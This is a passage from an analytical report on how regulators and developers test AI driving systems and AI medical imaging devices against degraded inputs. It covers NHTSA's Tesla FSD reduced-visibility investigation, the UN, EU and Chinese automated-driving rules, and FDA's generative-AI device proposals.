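A corruption test could support the first two claims, but how a result counts would depend on the system's visibility limit. Light fog with 500 m of visibility falls inside this system's domain, so a dangerous path there would count against the planner. Heavy fog with 100 m of visibility falls outside it, so the planner doesn't have to drive well there, but the monitor has to recognise the fog. If the developer claimed that the system worked down to 50 m, the planner would have to handle the heavy fog too.

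Synthetic fog is most useful when the case needs a large number of trials. Suppose the monitor may miss no more than one fog episode in 1,000. If it misses none in n independent episodes, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, so the developer needs around 3,000 episodes without a miss. Software could generate that many from existing recordings, while a test fleet might wait years for enough real fog. A thousand frames from one fog bank count as little more than one episode, because they are not independent.

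However, 3,000 successes in software-generated fog would prove little if the monitor had learned to recognise the software's pattern. The developer would also need a smaller set of real fog episodes to check whether the miss rates agree. The noise and fog in *Lost in Fog* would need particular care because the software adds them to each frame separately. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that real degradation carries over from one frame to the next, which could make it easier or harder for a monitor to detect.

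### The Tesla visibility investigation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after the company reported four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, in two documents both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The engineering analysis added two more model years, and the estimated number of vehicles covered rose from 2.41 million to 3.20 million.

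The alleged defect in FSD is that the software fails to detect when its cameras are degraded, as by glare or dust, and to warn the driver appropriately, not simply that it sees badly in those conditions. NHTSA has linked nine crashes to the alleged defect, with one death and one injury, and is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras had degraded. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, that software didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

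Alpamayo made a similar error in the clip where its text output stopped mentioning the vehicle ahead. Alpamayo and FSD are different systems, so the clip doesn't explain Tesla's crashes, but it suggests that a corruption test can produce a type of failure that matters on real roads.

The fatal crash was on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned that both the original and updated versions fail to detect degraded visibility or warn drivers properly.

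The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. As of March, NHTSA also didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and without those facts nobody outside Tesla can compare crashes before and after the update.

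On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), containing 24 requests, with a reply due by 12 August. News coverage up to November 2026 reported no recall, closure of the investigation or published reply.

### Questions in metres and seconds

Several of NHTSA's requests resemble corruption tests because they compare performance in clear conditions with that in fog, smoke or glare. The table pairs some of them with the most similar tests from earlier sections.

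| What NHTSA wants to know | Nearest test | What that test doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| How far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | BEVFormer's detection score under corruption | The distance in metres at a known visibility |
| Which conditions FSD can't recognise | DriveBench's questions about the type of corruption | Whether the car acts on what it recognises |
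| How long FSD takes to recognise a condition, alert the driver and disengage | None | – |
| How often the detection software is right, misses a condition or gives a false alarm | The alarm in *Lost in Fog* | A monitor that works without a clean image |
| How much each software change was expected to reduce crashes, and how much it did | None | – |

NHTSA will also accept weaker evidence for the detection distances. If Tesla has not measured them, it can supply comparable test data. If it has no such data either, it must describe how it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions and why. A corruption test could therefore count as comparable data if it used Tesla's own system and recorded the severity of the fog. NHTSA gives visibility range and fog density as examples of what to record.

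An example with invented numbers shows why detection distance matters. A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, and glare prevents its cameras from detecting the vehicle until it is 60 m away. Even if the software reacts instantly and brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs 64 m to stop. If a driver has to react first and takes 1.5 seconds, it needs 109 m. The driver could stop within 60 m only from about 73 km/h or less. A detector that finds 90% of vehicles under glare might therefore score well on a benchmark and still not prevent this crash, if it finds them only at 60 m.

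The glare therefore has to trigger the warning, before there is anything to hit. NHTSA asks how much time passes between each step, from when an obscuring condition such as glare first comes into view to when the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages. It also asks what the car does at that point, such as braking or steering. A system may pass a test that only checks whether it recognised the glare, yet alert the driver too late to react.

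NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers conditions that the vehicle can't clear itself. NHTSA notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure settings with some bright light. Several corruptions in DriveBench, including darkness and water on the lens, would count only if these measures failed. Software that darkens a finished image doesn't account for them, so the image may represent a condition that the car would have corrected.

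In April 2025, Tesla told investors that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA wants the test results, the versions of FSD that use the technique, and Tesla's assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. If, as the name suggests, the technique uses light readings from the sensor before they become an ordinary picture, a benchmark that adds glare to the finished picture can't test it. In Mammen and colleagues' glare test, the software turns the centre of the glare completely white, which removes any detail there, even if a real sensor would have recorded it.

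NHTSA pays as much attention to how the system alerts drivers as it does to the cameras. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied how this affected drivers' ability to respond. No test of the driving model would detect this change. NHTSA also asks about updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including whether they made the software miss more real hazards.

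It also asks whether Tesla's advertising matches what FSD can do. Its examples include Tesla's claim that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions and Elon Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers would see no obvious weather limit in a system advertised this way. A safety case that relied on drivers to take over in fog would have to show that they knew they might need to.

### Road miles and crashes

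Tesla often supports its safety claims with the distance its cars have driven. According to one post that NHTSA cites, the fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. That figure includes miles driven without FSD engaged, and most of the miles were presumably driven in good visibility. NHTSA therefore asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024.

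Even those figures won't provide a crash rate for fog or glare, because the request doesn't cover mileage broken down by visibility. Nine crashes could be many or few, depending on how far FSD had driven in such conditions. Comparing FSD with human drivers would also require the human crash rate in the same conditions, and people often slow down or stay home when visibility is very poor.

Road data has a big advantage over corruption tests because it includes real glare, dust and drivers. But rare failures take a long time to appear in it, and they have to happen on public roads first. A corruption test in 2021 could have checked whether the camera-only system detected glare before it lost track of the car ahead. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests it ran in reduced visibility before or after removing radar, and the response may show whether Tesla checked something similar.

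### Whether FSD includes a language model

NHTSA describes FSD as cameras and software that detect the road ahead and project a path. The terms "language model" and "vision-language" don't appear in either document of 18 March 2026 or in the letter of 2 July. In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a small group of customers. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe an upgraded vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos, and that entry doesn't mention a language model.

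FSD may still have a language component, since release notes are not a full technical description. But the investigation is evidence about what a regulator wants from a camera-based driving system, not about how language-based models perform. The requests on detection distances and warnings would apply just as well to Alpamayo if a carmaker sold a car that used it.

The same notes claim a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. They don't give the number of interventions or the conditions in which they occurred, so the claim is not evidence that the system improved in fog.

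### Rules in the US and at the United Nations

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began using a small number commercially in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the process and technical data behind that certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some federal standards didn't apply to the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

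The United Nations adopted its first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. They don't cover driver-assistance systems, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports, so they wouldn't apply to FSD as long as a driver has to supervise it. The rules come in two sets with the same requirements, one under each of two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty, whose members include the US, Canada and China, doesn't provide for this mutual recognition.

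The version under the 1958 treaty will be UN Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle rules, lists cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles within its scope. Its summary of the other version, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), says that a manufacturer needs:

- a system for managing safety;
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- a safety case for everything the system does while driving;
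- monitoring after the vehicles are in use.

WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that driverless vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must also show that its test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. A corruption test would have the best chance of being accepted here, but the manufacturer would presumably have to show that software fog affects the system in the same way as real fog. The benchmarks in earlier sections mostly lack that evidence.

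These rules depend heavily on the manufacturer's own argument. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that wrote the drafts, said at a UN meeting in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management. That approach lets a company choose tests that suit its sensors and operational design domain, but it makes companies harder to compare because they might use different fog at different severities. A shared corruption test could help, even if each company also needed its own tests.

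According to GlobalAutoRegs, the subjects that still needed work in May 2026, shortly before the vote, included software updates, the practical side of monitoring, and a draft guide that adds no new obligations. Updates matter a great deal for camera robustness because a new vision encoder could behave differently in fog from the one the manufacturer tested. A corruption test after every update would be an inexpensive way to check for this.

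Reports disagree about when the rules take effect. WAM gave a date about a month after the vote, but an official of the UN working group told AFP that he expected January 2027 (AFP report carried by the Korea Herald). The later date seems more likely for Regulation 185, because countries have time to object or decline to apply a regulation before it enters into force (United Nations, 2026). On that timetable, Regulation 185 had been adopted but was not yet in force in November 2026.

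Approval also would not settle whether the technology is safe. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but described them as the beginning of a framework, not a "definitive validation".

### The European Union and China

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it in large numbers. EU rules cap registrations of any one driverless model at 1,500 a year, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report from November. The cap limits the damage an undiscovered weakness could do, and no test before approval can guarantee such a limit. The EU would have to change the cap before Tesla could sell many of the million Cybercabs a year it reportedly hopes to build near Berlin from 2029.

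The EU's AI Act affects vehicles mostly indirectly. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to take the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing new rules under the EU's vehicle-approval law, but it doesn't apply them directly to the systems that law covers. The Act's article on robustness could therefore influence a future vehicle rule, but it doesn't by itself require a carmaker to test a driving model in fog.

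China voted for the UN rules and has also drafted its own mandatory standard for automated driving. The standard was going through approval in June 2026, according to Wang Xuemei (2026) in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. It sets minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation, adds standardised test scenarios, and includes training and information to stop users from relying on the system too much. These scenarios could make companies easier to compare than they are under the UN's approach, especially if they include fog or glare at fixed severities.

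### Why the benchmarks are missing

NHTSA didn't cite any public corruption benchmark in its two documents of 18 March 2026 or its letter of 2 July. None of the three contains the words "benchmark" or "corruption", or the names DriveBench, RoboDriveBench, ImageNet-C or nuScenes. This may be because the benchmarks are irrelevant to NHTSA's decision, or because similar evidence exists in files that the public can't see.

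There is a strong case that tests that score a model's answers are irrelevant to regulators. NHTSA is investigating whether a particular car detects glare and warns its driver, and GPT-4o's answers about foggy nuScenes scenes don't bear on that. Tesla doesn't publish its FSD model, so outside researchers can't easily run it on a public benchmark. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla didn't need regulatory approval, or a benchmark score, before selling its cars.

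Corruption tests of FSD itself would be relevant, though. NHTSA asks for every test, simulation and study related to the alleged defect, finished or planned, which would include any internal test with artificial fog. It also asks for the size of the data sets used for two versions of Tesla's camera-failure software, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and ten random examples of each condition that triggers a warning. An outside researcher would need similar information to judge a corruption benchmark.

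NHTSA's letter is good evidence that Tesla has relevant files that the public hasn't seen. NHTSA refers to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA also says that Tesla's internal documents often measure performance in "regressions", and asks Tesla to define the term. In software, a regression usually means that a new version does worse than an old one, so Tesla may already compare versions of FSD in poor visibility. The letter doesn't show how Tesla would do this, or whether it uses artificial fog.

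Tesla can't lawfully ignore the requests, and NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. But Tesla can ask for confidential treatment of business information by submitting a full version for NHTSA and a redacted one for the public. According to Soha, Tesla used this protection to hide the description of what happened in all four reports of Cybercab crashes with a supervising driver. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

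Both explanations are probably right, but they apply to different evidence. Public question-answering scores are missing because they are little help in judging a particular car, whereas Tesla's own tests in poor visibility, if it has done them, would be in files that it can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. NHTSA asked Tesla for the title, dates, purpose and findings of each test, so even a heavily redacted public version of Tesla's reply might reveal that the company had tested FSD with artificial glare. If the titles are redacted too, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Tesla tested thoroughly or not at all.

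## What medical developers and device regulators accept as evidence

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally reviews AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that drafts X-ray reports, before they can be sold. In August 2026, the FDA raised the possibility of formally using benchmarks in that review, whereas NHTSA's documents on Tesla never mention them. It is unclear whether the FDA's benchmarks would include blurred or noisy images.

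### Intended use decides the evidence

FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends mainly on what the software is for. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of software that Congress has excluded, such as hospital administration systems and patient records. Congress also excluded some software that gives clinicians recommendations, provided they can independently review the basis for them. That exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images directly, and FDA's January 2026 final guidance on decision-support software did not change this. A model that suggests a treatment from typed notes might therefore be exempt from FDA review, but one that drafts findings from an X-ray would not.

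The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI-enabled devices so far are in the middle one. Their makers usually use the 510(k) process, which requires them to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance in tests. High-risk devices need clinical evidence of their own.

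The maker also has to state the device's indications for use and support them with performance data. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), who all work at FDA but give their own views, explain in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that many scanners and image-processing tools have a very general indication, such as producing cross-sectional images of the body. Their makers support this indication with laboratory measurements, overall ratings of image quality and sample clinical images. They generally don't have to show that a radiologist can find a small tumour in the images. A maker that wants to claim this can submit supporting data and get a more specific indication.

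The wording of the indication would matter just as much for poor images. If a report-drafting tool's indication covers all adult chest X-rays, including portable ones, tests on sharp images alone would leave a gap in the evidence. If the indication excludes portable X-rays, the maker doesn't need evidence on them, but hospitals have to keep them away from the tool. A visibility limit does the same in a car's safety case.

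### What FDA has authorised

FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of 10 June 2026, none appeared to use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported after FDA published its August proposals that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, describes an apparent exception. It reports that on 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. UpDoc converses with the user, but a built-in fixed protocol determines the medical content. The disagreement may therefore be about definitions, because some people would call any product with a language model generative, while others would look at what the model decides. Either way, UpDoc is a weak precedent for a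 model that writes findings from an image.

A more relevant clearance came in September 2026. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software that detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and marks where they are. It runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, but it outputs locations rather than a written report. This makes it easier to test, because experimenters can compare its marks with radiologists' marks. Locating structures was the task on which MedGemma lost most of its accuracy in Cui and colleagues' corruption tests, so testing this kind of product on corrupted images could be quite informative.

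Tools that draft whole reports are at an earlier stage. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that FDA gave breakthrough designations to Cognita Chest X-Ray in March 2026 and to Aidoc's First Read in June. Both analyse chest X-rays and draft text for a radiologist to review, and Cognita's is a vision-language model. Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation is meant to speed up the development and review of promising devices. It isn't a clearance and doesn't show that FDA has accepted evidence that the tool works.

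Announcements like these offer little evidence about performance on poor images. Aidoc (2026) acknowledges that errors, inconsistencies and automation bias are known risks of using generative AI for reports, and says that clinicians keep final approval. To support First Read, it cites its products' use in nearly 2,000 hospitals, their analysis of more than 120 million patient cases, and the architecture First Read shares with an FDA-cleared triage tool. But the case count covers the company's whole platform, and the triage tool flags abdominal CT scans. A hospital can't determine from either how often First Read would miss a nodule on a blurred chest X-ray. Aidoc may have such a result, since companies don't normally publish them in press releases.

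### Images that look better and contain less

Corruption benchmarks make images look worse, whereas Delfino and colleagues are concerned with AI that makes an image look better even though the image contains less information about the patient. Hospitals use this kind of AI to remove noise or to build an image from fewer measurements, which can shorten an MRI scan or reduce the radiation in a CT scan.

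Their main example is Jensen and colleagues' experiment on cancer that had spread to the liver. Three readers looked at ordinary CT images and lower-dose images that AI had reconstructed.

| | Standard dose, conventional | Lower dose, AI reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' quality rating (out of 5) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio in the tumours | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Tumours detected (of 161) | 159 (98.8%) | 136 (84.5%) |

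The AI images scored better on both measures of quality, yet the number of missed tumours rose from 2 to 25. Because the dose and the software changed together, the experiment can't show which caused the misses. The lower dose alone may have lost the information, but readers couldn't tell from the images' appearance that anything was missing.

A common measure of image quality can have the same blind spot. Root mean squared error (RMSE) compares an image with a reference, pixel by pixel, and lower is better:

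RMSE = √((1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − rᵢ)²)

Here N is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and rᵢ is its brightness in the reference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scan is 320 pixels square and has a lesion 5 pixels square that is 100 brightness levels darker than its surroundings. An image that is missing the lesion but is otherwise perfect has an RMSE of about 1.6. An image that shows the lesion but is off by about 5 levels at every pixel has an RMSE of about 5. The first image therefore has the better RMSE, even though it is useless for finding the lesion.

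Delfino and colleagues added an artificial lesion to a brain scan and reconstructed the image from fewer measurements than usual. With a quarter of the usual measurements, the lesion was visible with both the conventional method and AI. With an eighth, it disappeared from both. The conventional image was then so poor that a radiologist would probably have noticed, but the AI image looked good enough to diagnose from. The AI image also had a lower root-mean-square error than the conventional image made from a quarter of the measurements, which still showed the lesion.

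AI reconstruction can add false findings too. Delfino and colleagues cite the case of a 30-year-old man whose hip scan showed cartilage damage that wasn't there.

None of MediMeta-C's seven corruptions resembles this problem, since noise, blur and pixelation all leave visible signs. A monitor that rated image quality would probably pass such an image. If a hospital used software to clean up its images before a report-drafting model read them, the software couldn't restore a nodule that the scanner hadn't recorded, but it could remove visible noise that might have made the model or the radiologist more cautious.

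Testing for this requires checking whether readers or models can still find something known to be in the image. This takes far more work than computing a number from the pixels, and Delfino and colleagues accept that nobody could do it for every use of a scanner. A report-drafting tool has a narrower purpose, but its reports can still mention dozens of findings.

### The two-axis risk scheme

FDA set out its ideas for generative AI in a 30-page discussion paper on 18 August 2026. FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't communicate what evidence FDA expects in future applications. The director of the FDA centre responsible told the news site STAT that formal guidance is the goal, according to Mondaq. That guidance could be a long way off, as FDA published its first discussion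 paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance only years later, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The proposed scheme rates each function of a device on how independently it acts and on how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The scale for independence runs from giving information that doesn't point to any particular action, to recommending an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone.

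In FDA examples cited by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives information. Unsupervised software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below unsupervised software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. FDA would judge how strongly an output directs someone by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the rating.

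A tool that drafts X-ray reports is hard to place on the scale of consequences because its errors vary widely in severity. A wrong draft about mild arthritis in a finger may do little harm, but one that omits a pneumothorax could be fatal. The FDA might have to rate the tool by its most serious plausible error or split its indication by body part.

A single rating for a device on the scale of independence would not show that supervision is less protective when images are corrupted. A draft that a radiologist must approve seems less risky than one that goes straight to a patient, and the FDA suggests that functions for patients may rate higher because patients can't check the output. But blur can make a draft hard for a radiologist to check too, so supervision protects patients least on the images where the model is most likely to be wrong.

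Covington also points out that FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid corresponds to the three existing device classes. A developer could place its tool on both scales and still not know whether it had to test it on 200 poor X-rays or 20,000.

By November, FDA had received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but asks FDA to refine them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Commentators also disagree about how new the proposals are. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) treats the proposed testing as much the same as the verification and validation that device makers already do. But according to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, the approach would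 almost certainly require changes to the law.

### Benchmarks as an exam

FDA bases its approach to testing on how the medical profession assesses doctors. Doctors take exams, work under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but nobody tests them on every case they might meet. For a device, FDA proposes benchmarking first and then "clinical confirmation", which tests the device under conditions closer to real care.

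The developer would have to test the finished device as users receive it, not just the foundation model. A company that built a product on MedGemma could not rely on the model's published score alone, because the company's prompts, settings and image processing could change the result. It would have to rerun the tests on its own product, as a carmaker would with the version of Alpamayo installed in its cars.

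Innolitics lists ten things that FDA would like benchmarks to cover. It summarises "robustness, reliability, reproducibility" as repeated runs, paraphrased questions, the order of inputs and long conversations. These mostly concern text and chance variation, which MediMeta-C doesn't measure. But this is a one-line summary, so the full paper may still address image quality, and several of the ten could be tested with degraded X-rays. The tests in the right-hand column are illustrations, not FDA's proposals.

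| FDA's benchmark element | A test with degraded X-rays that would fit |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Whether the draft still reports a large pneumothorax when the image is noisy |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Whether the draft states that blur prevents a judgement or reports clear lungs |
| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Whether an unchanged nodule measures larger after motion blur |
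| Robustness, reliability, reproducibility | Whether repeated runs on one poor image produce the same findings |
| Subgroup performance | Whether accuracy is lower for patients too ill to stand |

The deferral test would help with the refusals that complicated earlier results. Cheng and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, but FDA would treat false confidence as a safety failure. The test would also penalise excessive refusal, so a device couldn't pass by declining every imperfect image.

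DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes FDA as saying that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". For example, if testers applied MediMeta-C's seven corruptions at five severities to 1,000 X-rays, each X-ray would have 35 versions with one corruption, 525 with two different corruptions, and the original. If they also tried ten wordings of the reason for the examination and ran each combination five times, the tool would write about 28 million drafts. One radiologist working full time and grading a draft a minute would need more than 230 years to grade them all.

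Developers have good reason to test only a sample of poor images, but not to leave them out. They could choose faults that are common in the intended hospitals or likely to hide a dangerous finding. If radiologists found no serious errors in the draft reports for 300 unrelated blurred X-rays, the 95% upper confidence limit on the serious error rate for similar X-rays would be about 1%.

A language model could do some of the grading. Graders should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model, and FDA would apply the same expectation to a language model. DriveBench's grader was independent of the Qwen model it scored, but it still gave credit for a guess because it wasn't given the images. A grader of X-ray drafts would therefore also need reliable information about what the X-ray shows, such as findings confirmed by CT.

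FDA names three further weaknesses of public benchmarks. A model may have seen the test data in training, the scores may be too high to separate good models from better ones, and the cases may not represent real patients. According to FDA's summary of its November 2024 advisory committee meeting, agency scientist Badano also warned that developers can fit a model too closely to a benchmark's data.

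Corruption benchmarks are especially vulnerable to overlap between test images and training data. MediMeta-C adds noise and blur to public images, so a foundation model may have trained on the clean originals and their labels. It could then recognise a noisy copy and give the right label without being able to diagnose a new patient from an equally noisy scan. Adding new noise to the same images wouldn't solve this, so the test would need unpublished images.

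A shared exam would let FDA compare devices, which Innolitics sees as an advantage. But developers would also know what to train for. Di Salvo and colleagues found that training on corrupted images helps much less when the test uses a different kind of corruption. If FDA published its list of corruptions, a device could do well on those and still fail on a fault that wasn't listed. Keeping some of the test corruptions secret would reduce this problem.

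### Checks closer to the clinic

Innolitics describes five approaches to clinical confirmation, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
2. Run it silently in a hospital, with its outputs hidden from staff.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its outputs on real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, possibly with random assignment.

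FDA suggests that some devices might not need a prospective study. In tests on past data, it would allow synthetic cases where real ones are scarce, which is the clearest opportunity to use artificially corrupted images as evidence. For example, there may be too few blurred X-rays showing a rare finding to test on those alone. A developer could blur clear X-rays that show the finding, then check that the device behaves similarly on the few real examples.

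A silent trial, in which radiologists don't see the device's output, would measure how often a hospital's images are poor and how often the device misreads them. The pneumothorax alert at Northwestern ran this way. But a silent trial can't measure how often radiologists would accept a wrong draft. That would take a reader study or a study in which radiologists use the tool. If FDA didn't require either, a drafting tool could reach the market without anyone having measured how often radiologists accept its errors.

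To decide whether a device is good enough, FDA suggests comparing it with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. This comparison would change what a drop under corruption means. In another invented example, a median radiologist finds 85% of small nodules on clear X-rays and 60% on blurred ones, while a device finds 80% and 62%. The device loses 18 points to blur and the radiologist loses 25, so the device is more robust and slightly better on blurred images. But if one X-ray in ten is blurred, the device finds 78.2% of nodules overall and the radiologist finds 82.5%, because the radiologist is better on the clear X-rays that most patients have.

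FDA adds that the right comparison may be the clinician and device working together. This makes much more sense for a drafting tool, because the signed report affects the patient. The comparison also has to allow for a radiologist's other options. A good radiologist may ask for another X-ray if the first is badly blurred, and a score based only on nodule counts would not reflect that decision.

### Checks after approval

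The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, or watch for gradual changes in the device's inputs and performance.

Innolitics, which prepares FDA applications for companies, strongly supports accepting less study before launch in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument is persuasive for obvious failures, such as a draft report that describes the wrong body part, but less so for findings that both the draft and the radiologist miss,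 which may go unnoticed for years. Patients would also bear the consequences of any failure until someone noticed it.

Reviewing a random sample of outputs would catch few of the failures that poor images cause. Suppose clinicians review 1,000 drafts a month, one X-ray in ten is poor, and one in twenty of the poor ones has an important finding. The sample would contain about five poor X-rays with important findings. If the device missed 20% of such findings, the reviewers would see about one miss a month, too few to recognise a pattern quickly. If they reviewed 1,000 drafts from poor X-rays only, they would see about ten. To do this, the hospital would first have to record image quality reliably, and AI-enhanced images would make that harder.

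A fixed set of degraded X-rays would be more useful for detecting changes in the model. A company that builds on another firm's foundation model may find that the firm has updated it, and FDA asks in the paper how manufacturers should deal with this. Innolitics had suggested to FDA in 2024 that a company could repeat a performance test every night to detect such a change. Repeating a corruption test would take few resources, and a sudden fall in the score on noisy X-rays would reveal a change even if the score on clear ones stayed the same. But a fixed test set can't detect changes at the hospital, such as a new X-ray machine with a different kind of noise.

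A manufacturer can already agree on some changes with FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned changes and how it will assess them, and then doesn't need a new application for each one. FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. A plan could specify, for instance, that an update must not lower sensitivity on degraded X-rays by more than two percentage points.

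### Weak evidence and unpublished evidence

FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions in its databases, but they are much shorter than the manufacturers' applications. If a summary gives no results for poor images, the company may never have tested its product on them, or it may have given FDA results that the summary leaves out. Somebody needs to run a test in the first case, but FDA or the company only needs to publish existing results in the second. A hospital can't tell from the summary which is true, and either way it has to choose a product without that information. It could ask the manufacturer, or try the product on its own worst X-rays without using the output in patient care.

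Under one FDA proposal, the developer of a foundation model could voluntarily file details of its training data, known failures in healthcare and benchmark results with the agency. FDA would keep the file confidential, so hospitals would not see it, but device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. The file could help FDA spot a known weakness on noisy images. However, FDA recognises that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

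Five public documents about the proposals don't mention any corruption benchmark: FDA's news release, its web page for the discussion paper, Covington's analysis, the congressional report, and the main text of Delfino and colleagues' paper. None contains the word "corruption" or the names MediMeta-C, MedMNIST-C or ImageNet-C. The first four are short overviews, so this is only weak evidence about what FDA's reviewers know or what manufacturers submit.

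### Robustness in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI to be robust. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess before sale. The Act's detailed requirements would apply directly to such AI, on top of the medical device rules, but to cars only through later vehicle legislation. They were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has since postponed them.

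Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. A blurred X-ray or a failing detector could reasonably fall under that description. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a tool that detected poor images and requested a repeat might satisfy it better than one that always attempted a draft. The article requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a corruption test.

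Article 15 also requires manufacturers to state the system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. This would let hospitals see some of the existing evidence that they can't see now. It might not show how well the system performs on poor images, because a manufacturer could report a single accuracy figure measured almost entirely on clear ones.
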